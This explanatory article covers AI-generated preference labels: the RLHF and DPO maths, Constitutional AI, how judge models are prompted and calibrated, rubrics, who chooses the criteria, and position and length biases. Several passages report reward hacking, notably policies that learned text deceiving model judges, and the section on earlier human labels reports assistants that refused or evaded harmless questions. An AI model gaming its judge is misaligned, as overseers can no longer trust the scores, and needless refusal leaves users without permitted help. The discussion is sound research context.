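# AI-generated preference labels: using a model to judge which of two responses is better, and the risks of the feedback loop

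## Preference labels and the proposal to let a model supply them

A preference label records which of two responses to the same prompt is better. Developers train chat assistants on large collections of these labels because good behaviour in conversation is hard to define with rules but much easier to recognise by comparing two responses. At first people, usually paid crowdworkers, made every choice. Since the end of 2022, developers have had language models make some of the choices. Such a model is called a judge, and its choices are AI preference labels.

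Training on human preference labels is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). When a model supplies some or all of the labels, it is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Most of the method is the same, so it makes sense to start with RLHF.

### One comparison, from label to policy

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey of the statistics behind the method, takes its running example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's reactions to language models. In the example, two models answered a question about who the president of South Africa is. Flan-T5-XXL, an older Google model, answered only "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa as president at the time of its last update and advised checking a recent source. The person who saw both answers preferred GPT-4's.

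Comparisons like this one enter late in a model's training. Developers first train the model to predict the next word (strictly, the next token) in a large body of text, then fine-tune it on example responses written by people. Writing those examples is slow, and qualities such as tact or caution have no single correct response to imitate. So developers next have the model write two responses to each prompt and ask a rater to pick one. The model being trained is called the policy. Two different models wrote the responses in the PRISM pair, but in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, Lambert advises collecting labels on text from the policy itself or a closely related model. Models write differently, so labels on another model's text are a less dependable guide for training the policy.

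A label covers two responses to one prompt, while training needs a verdict on a great many responses that nobody has compared. Developers fill the gap with a reward model, which gives any single response a numerical score *r*. They usually build it by taking a pretrained language model, removing its final layer and putting in its place one that outputs a single number. They then adjust it to make this loss as small as possible, averaged over all the labelled pairs:

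$$-\log \sigma\big(r(\text{preferred}) - r(\text{rejected})\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function σ turns a difference in scores into a probability. Suppose the reward model gives the Ramaphosa answer 1.2 and the Zuma answer 0.7. The difference is 0.5 and σ(0.5) is about 0.62, so the reward model assigns a 62% probability to the choice the person made. The loss is −log 0.62, or 0.47. If the two scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.38 and the loss 0.97. Training adjusts the scores to lower the loss, here by widening the gap in favour of Ramaphosa. The loss depends only on this gap, so scores of 101.2 and 100.7 would give the same loss. A reward therefore has meaning only relative to the reward for another response to the same prompt.

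A label can also be soft, meaning it gives probabilities instead of a single winner. For a label of 0.6 against 0.4, the loss becomes −0.6 log σ(*d*) − 0.4 log σ(−*d*), where *d* is the difference in scores. This loss is lowest at *d* of about 0.41, where σ(*d*) equals 0.6. If the label names a single winner, the loss for that pair alone keeps falling as the winner's score lead grows.

The formula doesn't depend on who made the choice or whether it was right. If the rater had clicked on the Zuma answer by mistake, the same arithmetic would have pushed the scores the other way. This makes it easy to replace the rater with a model.

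Once the reward model is in place, the policy writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Early systems usually used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far each update can move the policy.

The reward model is only an approximation, though, and a policy trained only to maximise its score can produce bad text that scores well. Developers therefore subtract a Kullback-Leibler (KL) penalty, so that the policy maximises average reward minus β times its divergence from a reference model, usually the policy as it stood before reinforcement learning. The divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the logarithm of the policy's probability for each response divided by the reference model's. Liu and colleagues give the exact solution, in which the best policy multiplies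 the reference model's probability for each response by exp(*r*/β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to give either answer about South Africa, and the reward gap is still 0.5. With β = 1, the trained policy names Ramaphosa 62% of the time. With β = 0.1, it does so more than 99% of the time. A weak penalty thus turns a modest difference in scores into near certainty, even when the scores are wrong.

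Direct preference optimisation (DPO) runs the same relation backwards. If a reward determines the best policy, then a policy also implies a reward, namely β times the logarithm of the ratio between its probability for a response and the reference model's, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term drops out when one subtracts the reward for one response from the reward for another. Putting the implied rewards into the loss above gives

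$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(\text{preferred})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{preferred})} - \log\frac{\pi(\text{rejected})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{rejected})}\right]\right)$$

where π is the policy and π_ref the reference model. Developers can minimise this directly on the labelled pairs, with no separate reward model and no need to generate new responses during training. DPO is simpler to run, but it keeps the assumption that one hidden score per response explains everybody's choices, and it depends on the labels just as much.

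### Why human labels became the bottleneck

Early RLHF used modest amounts of preference data. Manning's *Alignment through principles*, a textbook chapter, puts the reward-model data for InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 instruction-following model, at about 33,000 prompts. But a developer has to keep buying more labels for every new product, every policy change, and every fault found in a deployed model.

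According to Lambert, a contract of around $500,000 for preference labels is small. It might run for six weeks, with labels arriving in weekly batches. The buyer and the vendor spend the first weeks correcting the labeling instructions, and much of the early data is discarded. The buyer hopes the labels will visibly improve the model by the fourth or fifth week. For mathematics and programming, where qualified raters are scarce, buyers must book weeks ahead. Delay makes the labels less useful, because they should judge the current policy's responses and the policy keeps changing. Meta collected its preference data for Llama 2 in 14 stages.

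Raters also disagree. The loss above assumes that every label comes from the same underlying scale of quality, but annotators differ in expertise, attention and values, and Liu and colleagues warn that ignoring these differences can bias the reward model. Some disagreement is error and some is honest difference of opinion, and the label alone doesn't show which. Many raters also share biases, which collecting more labels of the same kind will not average out. Lambert lists tendencies to judge a response by its opening words, to favor flattery and to prefer longer responses.

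Some tasks are also too hard for a rater to assess. Many people cannot tell which of two long proofs contains a gap, for example, and a rater who cannot will end up recording which proof looks more convincing. As models improve, more of their work becomes too hard for raters to assess, and the original proposal for AI labels is based on that expectation.

### Constitutional AI

The proposal came from the AI company Anthropic in December 2022. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) kept the RLHF pipeline but replaced the human labels for harmlessness only. They began with an assistant trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. They then had it criticise and rewrite its answers according to a written principle, and fine-tuned a fresh model on the rewrites.

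This second model then wrote two responses to each harmful prompt. A judge chose between them according to a principle, a sentence stating what "better" means. The full set of principles is called the constitution. The researchers combined the judge's 182,831 labels with 135,296 human labels for helpfulness to train a single reward model, which they then used for reinforcement learning as usual. Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant less harmful than assistants trained with human harmlessness labels.

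One of the four motives Bai and colleagues gave was to find out how much AI systems could help supervise other AI systems, so that a small amount of careful human oversight would have more effect. They added that the supervisor's abilities have to keep pace with those of the model it supervises, and that the supervisor has to remain aligned with its developers' intentions.

The researchers also wanted to get rid of evasive answers, which their own human labels had encouraged. Crowdworkers had rewarded evasion in response to harmful prompts, and the resulting assistant often refused controversial questions and could stay evasive for the rest of a conversation. By late 2022 the researchers wanted an assistant that engaged with harmful prompts and explained its objections. They told the crowdworkers who tested the new models to prefer such answers, but the human harmlessness labels they used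 for comparison dated from the earlier period, and they suspected that a reward model trained on those labels still rewarded evasion. Another aim was to shorten the time between experiments. With a model as the judge, a team that changes its mind about what "better" means can rewrite the principle and rerun the labelling instead of collecting human labels again.

The remaining motive was transparency. Even when a developer publishes tens of thousands of labels, nobody can read them all and work out what they add up to, so a page of principles that anyone can read is an improvement. The transparency is only partial, because the principles show what the developers asked for, and what the model learned depends on how the judge applied them.

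Bai and colleagues warned that giving more supervision to AI means "further automating (and quite possibly obscuring) decision making". They pointed out that RLHF had already taken a step in this direction, since the policy learns from a reward model's scores and no person looks at most of its responses. Their partial remedy was to have models write out their reasoning. Their own results from the rewriting stage cast some doubt on this remedy. The written criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, yet the rewritten answers were generally less harmful, so reading a model's written reasoning evidently does not guarantee finding the cause of the outcome. They also worried that developers who need less human feedback may release systems that people have hardly observed.

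### Where the human input goes

The paper's abstract describes the training as free of "any human labels identifying harmful outputs". This is accurate, but it applies only to the harmlessness labels. The researchers noted that they still relied on people to judge helpfulness.

Human judgement about harm had mostly moved to an earlier stage, partly into the writing of the principles. Researchers at Anthropic wrote 16 principles for the labelling stage, and the judge received one at random for each comparison. They said they had chosen these in a fairly ad hoc way and thought a wider group should redo the work. A few researchers thus made decisions that a crowd of raters had previously made pair by pair.

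People also wrote the worked examples at the start of the judge's prompt. Each example contained a principle, a conversation and two responses, in the same format as the real question. In a variant where the judge reasoned before choosing, people wrote the example reasoning too.

Human influence is least visible in the judge itself. One of the principles asks for the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give, and the judge can apply it only by using what it has learned about such people. In the basic version, the judge was a pretrained model that had learned this from text, most of it presumably written by humans. In the variant with written reasoning, the judge was the helpful assistant, which had already gone through RLHF on human labels. Any slant in those labels could therefore pass into the new ones without a human rater taking part.

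People also wrote 42,496 of the harmful prompts used in the experiment (a model produced the other 140,335) and made more than 18,000 comparisons to test the finished models.

A careless human rater spoils only their own labels. When people instead write principles for a model to apply, an ambiguous principle or a consistent bias in the model can skew every comparison it affects in the same direction.

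### What developers disclose about current practice

AI labels have spread well beyond the original experiment. Lambert reports that many teams new to RLHF skip human preference data and rely on AI feedback or existing reward models. In *Lecture 7* of his course, he says that developers more broadly turned to model-generated training data because it was cheaper and faster, and that this worked only once models of GPT-4's class were available. Anthropic's 2022 judge predated GPT-4, but it had the narrow task of picking the less harmful of two responses.

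According to Lambert, the balance between human and AI preference labels in the latest leading models is unknown. As of 2026, he knows of no open model whose developers have released all their human preference data along with the methods they used to collect it.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a model released in July 2026, describes post-training aimed at the values in Claude's constitution, a much later document than the 16 principles of 2022. It lists synthetic data from other models among the training material. It also reports that Anthropic uses crowdworkers for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing, so people still choose between responses. The card's account of training data and crowd work does not mention AI preference labels.

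Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), a disclosure for the European market, confirms that the company used preference data during reinforcement learning and that language models, some of them unreleased, produced part of the training data. User feedback from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons may also go into training. The summary lists preference data and synthetic data under separate headings and does not state how much they overlap.

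Anthropic has stated that Claude uses the constitution to construct training data, including rankings of possible responses. A ranking of two responses is a preference label, so the 2022 practice of having a model supply these labels continues in some form. However, the training summary for Opus 5 omits the number of preference labels, the share that came from models, and the identity of the judge. An outsider cannot tell from it whether an earlier Claude did the judging or how often a person checked the judgments.

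## Asking the model which response is better

Developers disclose little about how they prompt a judge today, but published experiments describe the labelling step in detail. Researchers write a criterion, put it in a prompt with the two responses, extract an answer from the judge's output and store it as a label. Changing any of these steps can change the label, even with the same judge and responses.

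### From criterion to stored label

For the harmlessness labels in Constitutional AI, Bai and colleagues put each randomly drawn principle into a fixed layout:

```
Consider the following conversation between a human and an assistant:
[the conversation so far]
[one principle]
Options:
(A) [first response]
(B) [second response]
The answer is:
```

The text ends there, so the most likely continuation is one of the two options. The worked examples came before this text, each with its own randomly chosen principle.

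A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, so the researchers could read off the judge's log-probabilities for (A) and (B) and rescale them, without having the judge write anything. Suppose a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi. Response A refuses in one line, and response B refuses and explains that this would invade the neighbour's privacy. The judge gives (A) a log-probability of −1.6 and (B) one of −1.2, which correspond to probabilities of 0.20 and 0.30. The remaining half belongs to continuations that name neither option, and is dropped when the two are rescaled. Dividing 0.20 and 0.30 by their sum gives a soft label of 0.40 for A and 0.60 for B. The label depends only on the difference between the two log-probabilities, which is 0.4 here, so σ(0.4) also gives 0.60 for B.

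The stored record contains the conversation, the two responses and the two probabilities, but not the principle, so a reward model trained on many such records learns a blend of all 16 principles. Bai and colleagues had the qualitative impression that this blend made the reward model noticeably more robust than a single principle did. They also found that they could steer the result by editing the principles. Rewording some to discourage overreacting or accusing the user seemed to improve the assistant's behaviour.

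Google researchers used a similar procedure in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale et al., 2024), the first direct comparison of human and AI labels. They had PaLM 2, Google's 2023 model family, label pairs of Reddit summaries, helpful replies and harmless replies. The prompt contained introductory instructions, optional examples, the pair and a closing line such as "Preferred Summary=". They took the model's probabilities for "1" and "2" and averaged them over two runs with the responses in opposite orders, because judges often favour a position. For the harmlessness task, the prompt asked for the more harmful response, so the judge's choice was the one to reject, and recording it as the preferred response would reverse every label.

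A developer can also let the judge write out its verdict, then search the text for the chosen letter. *Aligning Large Language Models from Self-Reference AI Feedback with one General Principle* (Bao, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that this search failed on about a fifth of pairs when the judge was the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, and on well under 1% with the 70-billion-parameter version. The researchers discarded the pairs where the search failed. In some of these pairs, the judge had found both responses unacceptable, so discarding them removes cases of that kind from the training data.

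### Soft, hard and clamped labels

A hard label turns 0.60 into 1 and 0.40 into 0. When the judge answered without reasoning first, Bai and colleagues found that soft labels led to much better results than hard ones. They suspected this was because the judge was well calibrated, meaning that when it gives a response an 80% probability of being better, that response is better about 80% of the time. Their 52-billion-parameter judge came reasonably close to this on test questions about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

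Overconfident labels do harm through the reward model's loss. At the start of training, the reward model scores the two responses about equally, and the size of the gradient on the score difference is the label minus 0.5. That is 0.10 for a label of 0.60 and 0.49, almost five times as large, for a label of 0.99. Training on the 0.60 label settles at a score difference of about 0.41, while training on the 0.99 label settles at about 4.6. If the judge gives a label of 0.99 with only a slight reason to prefer the winner, the reward model learns a large difference anyway. The policy will then earn a large reward for whatever set the winner apart, even if that was only a turn of phrase.

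Overconfident labels do the most harm where the judge is wrong. Suppose the judge picks the better response in 70 of 100 difficult pairs. If it gives its choice a probability of 0.70 each time, the average log loss against the true answers is 0.61. If it gives 0.99 each time, the average loss is 1.39. Labeling every pair 0.50, which carries no information, would give a loss of 0.69. The agreement rate is 70% whether the judge gives 0.70 or 0.99, so agreement alone can't reveal the overconfidence.

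Written reasoning made the 2022 judge overconfident. By the end of its reasoning, the model had usually stated which option it preferred, so it put nearly all the probability on that option's letter. The researchers therefore clamped the probabilities, forcing each one into a fixed range. Clamping to 20–80% helped slightly and 40–60% helped more, so they used 40–60%. Assistants trained without clamping learned to give more extreme responses.

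Clamping reduces the effect of the judge's overconfidence but doesn't recover its real uncertainty. A blatant case at 0.999 and a close call at 0.95 both become 0.60, so the result is a hard label with less influence on training. Bai and colleagues give no figures for any of these comparisons, and 40–60% is better seen as a setting that worked for one judge than as a general rule.

Later measurements confirm that reasoning makes a judge more certain of its answers. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, had models judge pairs with and without a brief written explanation. They placed the possible verdicts on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured the spread of the judge's probabilities over them. For Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, the average standard deviation on one benchmark fell from 0.318 without an explanation to 0.215 with one.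 For OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o, it fell from 0.065 to 0.002. GPT-4o was nearly certain even without an explanation, so a "soft" label read from such a judge is already close to a hard one. The remaining spread was still useful, since averaging over the judge's probabilities picked the better response more often than taking its top answer did in 92 of 120 comparisons.

The 2022 judge was also a pretrained model, while most judges today are chat models. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which fine-tuning and RLHF substantially worsened pretrained models' calibration. A developer who follows the 2022 recipe with a chat model should therefore check that the model's probabilities are calibrated before using them as labels.

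Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, ran such a check on a judge of whether solutions to maths problems were correct. They sorted its probabilities into ten bands and compared the average probability in each band with the share of solutions that were right. The average gap was 0.141 when they read the probabilities from the option letters, even after averaging over both option orders and correcting the scale with 1,024 labelled answers. A version of the same model with a specially trained output layer had a gap of 0.074. But this version was overconfident on problems that the policy mostly failed, where it gave an average probability of 0.28 and only 17% of solutions were correct.

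The two researchers work for FuturixAI, the company that built the better judge. A maths solution has a right answer, which a preference between two polite replies often lacks. The researchers had predicted that their judge would train a better policy than the option-letter judge, but they say the evidence for this was only partial. The case against overconfident labels therefore still depends more on the arithmetic and the 2022 observations than on measured differences between trained policies.

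A judge's internal activations may retain some of the uncertainty that its verdict leaves out. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) fitted a simple linear formula to the activations of reasoning judges. The formula gave better-calibrated confidence than asking the judge how sure it was or sampling several verdicts, and used about a tenth of the compute. In *Opening LLM Judges* (2026), a similar formula fitted to 256 human labels raised the average score across three benchmarks from 0.550 to 0.634, but all of the gain came from LLMBar, a test of instruction-following. On the other two benchmarks, the formula did worse than the judge's stated verdict.

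Model judges can also be overconfident across a whole dataset. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), human readers preferred stories from a reasoning model 58.0% of the time, while a panel of model judges preferred them 98.3% of the time. Three of the five judge set-ups used the same Llama model, so the panel is weaker evidence than five independent judges. Still, a policy trained on hard labels from this panel would learn that one style of story nearly always wins, even though human readers were not far from evenly split.

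### Instructions, examples and sampled reasoning

The most detailed early evidence on prompt wording comes from Lee and colleagues. They tested different prompts on 3,000 to 4,000 human-labelled pairs per task and measured how often the judge agreed with the human labels. The basic prompt told the judge that it was an expert rater and asked which response was better. For summaries, the detailed prompt also defined coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, much like the instructions a human rater receives.

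| Prompt | Summaries | Helpful dialogue | Harmless dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare | 76.1% | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Bare, two examples | 75.7% | 66.8% | 72.1% |
| Bare, reasoning first | 77.5% | 69.1% | 70.6% |
| Detailed | 77.4% | 67.6% | 70.1% |
| Detailed, eight examples | 69.8% | – | – |
| Detailed, reasoning first | 78.0% | 67.8% | 70.1% |

The effects are small. With samples of this size, each figure has a standard error of nearly one percentage point, so many of the gaps could be due to chance. The clearest result is the fall to 69.8% with eight examples. Examples helped only on harmless dialogue. The researchers checked whether they had chosen a bad example for summaries by trying ten different ones with the bare prompt, and the best only matched the bare prompt with no example. They suggest that the judge could already do the task and that the examples interfered. Bao and colleagues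 saw the same pattern with Llama 2 judges, where adding one example lowered the accuracy of the resulting reward models by about one point.

Lee and colleagues also tried self-consistency, which meant sampling 16 rationales for each pair and averaging the resulting probabilities. In principle this makes the labels less extreme, because different rationales can reach different verdicts. Agreement on summaries was 78.0% with a single rationale at temperature 0, where the model always writes its most likely next word. With 16 rationales, agreement fell to 76.2% at temperature 0.3, which adds a little randomness, and to 72.8% at temperature 1. The experiment changed both the temperature and the number of rationales, but four samples did about as well as sixteen, so the randomness is the more likely cause of the drop. In one rationale written at temperature 1, the judge attributed a detail to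 the wrong summary. Bai and colleagues, by contrast, had found a small gain from averaging five samples on their own test questions.

A two-point gain in agreement may matter more than it appears to. Lee and colleagues trained one policy on labels from the bare prompt and another on labels from the detailed prompt with reasoning. People preferred the second policy's summaries 59% of the time, or 55% after a correction for length. Yet the second policy's reward model matched held-out human choices less often than the first policy's, at 74.2% against 77.9%. An experiment with only two policies can't explain this reversal, but it does give a reason to choose prompts by what the trained policy writes as well as by how often the labels match human choices.

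### Judges that reason at length

The rationales in Lee and colleagues' summary experiments averaged 61 tokens, or a few sentences. Developers have since trained models to reason at length before answering. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested small models from Alibaba's Qwen 3 family, which can run with this reasoning on or off. The models judged pairs from RewardBench, a public set of response pairs whose better response is already known, and saw each pair in both orders.

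Reasoning raised the average accuracy of the 4-billion-parameter judge by 10.5 points and used less than twice the compute. The gain was concentrated in difficult conversations (60.1% to 78.8%) and in maths and coding problems (77.1% to 96.1%), and was only one point on easy conversations. Reasoning evidently helps most when a judge can find an error by working through the responses, and it may help less with a choice between two tones of voice. The smallest judge, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored below 50% on difficult conversations and on safety, with or without reasoning.

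Lee and colleagues' finding that reasoning helps has therefore held up, and the effect is now much larger. Examples work somewhat better than before. Seven of them added 4.5 points for the 4-billion-parameter judge but used eight times the compute of the plain prompt. Combining several answers no longer does harm, but it added about one point and used three times the compute, so repeated sampling still doesn't seem worth the extra compute.

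Agreement figures like these are a weak guide to what a reasoning judge will do in training. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) treated scores from OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b as the ground truth. They trained smaller Qwen 3 judges to imitate those scores, some with reasoning and some without. The two kinds of judge matched gpt-oss-120b to a fairly similar degree, but the policies trained with them differed. Policies trained with non-reasoning judges earned rising scores from those judges while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Policies trained with reasoning judges scored highly with gpt-oss-120b as well.

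Those high scores are poor evidence of quality, because the policies had learned to write text that deceived model judges, including gpt-oss-120b. The reasoning judges also had to learn from gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning, not only its scores, and longer reasoning produced better-scoring policies. A developer without access to a stronger model's reasoning shouldn't expect the same results.

### Pairs, scores and rubrics

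The judge can also grade each response separately, and the response with the higher grade is preferred. Lee and colleagues asked for a score from 1 to 10, then averaged the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. This average can separate two responses that have the same most likely score. For example, if one summary gets a 7 with probability 0.6 and an 8 with probability 0.4, and another gets a 7 with probability 0.6 and a 6 with probability 0.4, the most likely score for both is 7, but the averages are 7.4 and 6.6.

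Such ties are common. When Wang and colleagues kept only the most likely score on a nine-point scale, GPT-4o gave both responses the same score in 17% of RewardBench pairs, and Llama-3.1-8B did so in 35%. The averages still identified the better response in about 70% of those tied pairs.

Whether direct comparison or separate scoring works better depends on the judge. GPT-4o was right on 90.5% of RewardBench pairs when it compared the responses directly and 88.0% when it scored them separately. Llama-3.1-8B did better with separate scoring, at 79.3% against 74.2% for direct comparison. Wang and colleagues think that comparing two long texts in one prompt requires a more capable model. Asking the judge for a brief explanation usually made separate scoring less accurate, because it narrowed the spread of scores that made the averages informative, but it helped the smaller models a great deal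 with direct comparison. The models were from 2024 and wrote only short explanations, so this result doesn't contradict the gains from long reasoning.

Bao and colleagues found that direct comparison worked better than scoring even with a fairly small judge, a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Reward models trained on its comparisons matched human choices 74.5% of the time, against 71.3% for those trained on labels derived from its scores. The judge wrote out each score instead of averaging over the possible scores, which may explain some of the difference.

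During reinforcement learning, scoring each response separately takes less computation than comparing pairs. Liu, Yu and colleagues generated eight responses to each prompt at every training step. Scoring them takes eight judgements, while comparing every pair takes 28, or 56 if the judge sees each pair in both orders, so they used scores for most of their experiments. The difference matters much less for a fixed set of labelled pairs, which only has to be judged once.

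Either format can use a rubric, a list of criteria that the judge checks one by one. The safety rubrics written by Jayarao and colleagues set out what a correct refusal contains, and they penalise both hedging and refusing a harmless request. With a rubric and no reasoning, the 4-billion-parameter judge reached 95.3% on safety pairs, compared with 87.7% with reasoning and no rubric. The 1.7-billion-parameter judge also did better with the rubric, but the smallest judge did worse with it than with the plain prompt. On maths and coding problems, the gains from reasoning were far larger than any from the rubric. This difference makes sense because safety labels depend on what a developer has decided to allow, and a judge that hasn't been told this can't work it out by reasoning.

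A rubric may also make the choice of judge less important. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) had models score texts on written criteria and used the scores to account for people's preferences. Replacing the judge with others from different model families, with 12 to 27 billion parameters, changed the results by a few hundredths at most. If that holds more widely, a better judge can't compensate for criteria that leave out what people care about.

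How a developer combines the criteria can matter as much as the criteria themselves. In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026), a language model assigned attributes to each response, and fixed rules turned those attributes into a preference label. The same model also judged the pairs directly. The two methods agreed on 350 of 443 pairs. Policies trained on the rule-based labels refused benign requests 5.1 percentage points less often than policies trained on the direct judgements. The prompts and the underlying model were the same, so the difference came from the labelling method. The lower refusal rate alone doesn't show which policies were better, since a policy that refuses less may also comply with more harmful requests.

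However, rubrics haven't been enough to make weak judges work well in training. Liu, Yu and colleagues gave their non-reasoning judges rubrics written by gpt-oss-120b, but the policies trained with those judges still did poorly when gpt-oss-120b evaluated them. Several leading developers now combine rubrics with reasoning or direct comparison. Agnihotri and Kapoor, summarising the companies' technical reports, write that DeepSeek-V4 learned from a rubric-guided judge that produces written evaluations. For Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, the judge writes a rubric and then ranks responses through a tournament of paired comparisons. They add that neither developer reports whether the judge's scores are calibrated.

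### Who chooses the criterion

All these methods apply a standard that someone has chosen. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026), a philosophical analysis, gives three reasons for acting on a label. Under extension, the rater predicts what the developer would have decided, and the developer may overrule any answer. Under evidence, the rater supplies information about something else, such as whether a claim is true or what a community finds offensive. Under authority, the raters' choice counts because of who they are, usually a representative sample of the public, and the developer has agreed to be bound by that choice.

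In Constitutional AI, the labels extend the judgement of the researchers who wrote the principles, while the judge's training data supplies evidence about what words such as "harmful" mean in a particular case. Coyne thinks this combination is often incoherent when humans do the rating, because they can't follow the developer's view and an independent standard at once.

The wording of the principle determines how much is left to the judge. Bao and colleagues used a single principle, which was to choose the response that does the best for humanity. Their judge wrote its own answer to the prompt, then criticised both responses using that answer as a reference before choosing one. With the 13-billion-parameter judge, the resulting reward models matched human choices 78.2% of the time, compared with 74.5% for a plain comparison. So a very general principle can produce labels that people agree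 with. But such a principle specifies almost nothing, so the standard applied comes from the judge's training, in this case the training Meta had given Llama 2.

Publishing the principles lets outsiders inspect and criticise them, but it doesn't give outsiders the right to change them. When Claude ranks responses by Anthropic's published constitution, the rankings are still, in Coyne's terms, an extension of Anthropic's judgement.

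Public consultation can give labels a different kind of authority. In Collective Constitutional AI, a variant that Coyne discusses, a group chosen to be representative picks the principles that the judge applies. Coyne argues that if the developer selects participants who agree with it, or overrules them when they disagree, they lose the independence that gave their choice its authority. A developer that still advertises the result as the public's choice would appear to hand over responsibility while keeping control. Even in a well-run consultation, participants approve only a list of principles and never see the thousands of pairs the judge applies them to.

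How to test the labels also depends on where the criterion comes from. Agreement with crowdworkers is a good test if the labels are meant to predict what such people prefer, but a bad one if the developer wants something else, as Anthropic did in 2022 when its older human labels favoured evasive answers. The source of the criterion also affects what the probabilities in a soft label mean. If the label represents a population, 0.60 should match the share of people who prefer that response, and converting it to a hard label discards the preference of the other 40%. If the label extends the developer's judgement, 0.60 reflects only the judge's uncertainty about what the developer would choose, which the developer can resolve by reading the two responses.

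## Position, length and style biases

A judge can make random mistakes, called noise, or mistakes in a consistent direction. Imagine a judge that makes the same choices as people but flips one label in five at random. If 70% of people prefer response A to response B, A wins 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% of this judge's labels. The noise shrinks A's margin, but A is still ahead, and a reward model trained on enough labels will still score A higher.

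Suppose now that people prefer the longer response in 80% of pairs, and a second judge always picks the longer one. Like the first judge, it agrees with people on 80% of pairs. But it is wrong on every pair where people prefer the shorter response, and collecting more of its labels only repeats the mistake. A policy trained on these labels can learn to exploit this bias.

Neither the agreement rate nor Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement two raters would reach by chance, distinguishes these two judges. Kappa is 0.6 for both if the better response is equally likely to appear first or second. Calibration doesn't distinguish them either, because the second judge is perfectly calibrated if it gives the longer response a probability of 0.80 every time. Asking the same questions again doesn't help, since a biased judge can be very repeatable. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability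 without Validity*, tested 21 judges and found that Qwen 3 8B had the strongest position bias, yet scored 0.992 out of 1 for giving the same verdicts on repeated runs.

Splitting the pairs by whether people chose the longer or the shorter response separates the two judges. The noisy judge agrees with people on 80% of each group, while the other judge agrees on every pair where people chose the longer response and on none where they chose the shorter. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) measures length bias by this difference between the groups. It also reports a real case of accuracy hiding a bias, in judges that compare answers about images and tend to favour the more informative one. That preference was misleading in only 32% of the original pairs, and the judges were right more than 65% of the time. When the researchers rebalanced the data so that the preference was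 misleading in half the pairs, accuracy fell to just above chance.

### Position

Position bias is a judge's tendency to prefer a response because of its position in the prompt. To test for it, researchers show the judge the same pair twice, in opposite orders. A judge that picks the same slot both times has picked a different response each time. When Lee and colleagues ran this test on their summary pairs, the large version of PaLM 2 picked the same slot twice in 18% of pairs, the small version in 21% and the extra-small version in 56%. In those pairs, the large model chose the first slot 94% of the time, whereas the small and extra-small models chose the second slot 91% and 99% of the time.

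Small judges can still do badly on this test. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports contradictory verdicts on 76% of pairs for Llama 3 8B, 44% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model and 25% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Larger recent models do better, though how much better depends on the test. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used pairs from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between answers from two anonymous models. Claude Opus 4.6 was inconsistent on 12.6% of these pairs and gpt-oss-120b on 20%. But *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) found that swapping the order of the responses hardly changed the verdicts of five models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

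The choice of pairs may explain some of this gap. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that position bias is strongest when the two responses are close in quality. The task also matters. On machine-written summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) found that Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second slot in both orders for 794 pairs and the first slot in both orders for one. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) estimated almost no position effect for the same model on short factual answers. A developer therefore has to run the swap test on the pairs it wants to label.

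A test for position bias should count how often the judge contradicts itself when the responses are swapped, as well as measure its overall lean towards one slot, because errors towards the first slot and errors towards the second can cancel out in the lean. Norman and colleagues measured the lean as the difference between one slot's share of wins and one half. It was 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, which therefore favoured one slot about 69% of the time, and only 0.004 for Claude Opus 4.6. Yet Opus 4.6 was inconsistent on one Chatbot Arena pair in eight, although that figure comes from a different dataset.

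The usual correction for position bias is to average the judge's probabilities over the two orders. Suppose a judge gives A a probability of 0.70 when A comes first and 0.40 when A comes second. The average is 0.55, a weak preference for A. Xu and colleagues use a model in which the log-odds of choosing the first response are the quality gap plus a constant position term. The log-odds for A are 0.85 when it comes first and −0.41 when it comes second, which gives a quality gap of 0.22 and a position term of 0.63. Position therefore mattered almost three times as much as quality for this pair. A quality gap of 0.22 corresponds to a probability of 0.555, so the average was very close to the model's estimate.

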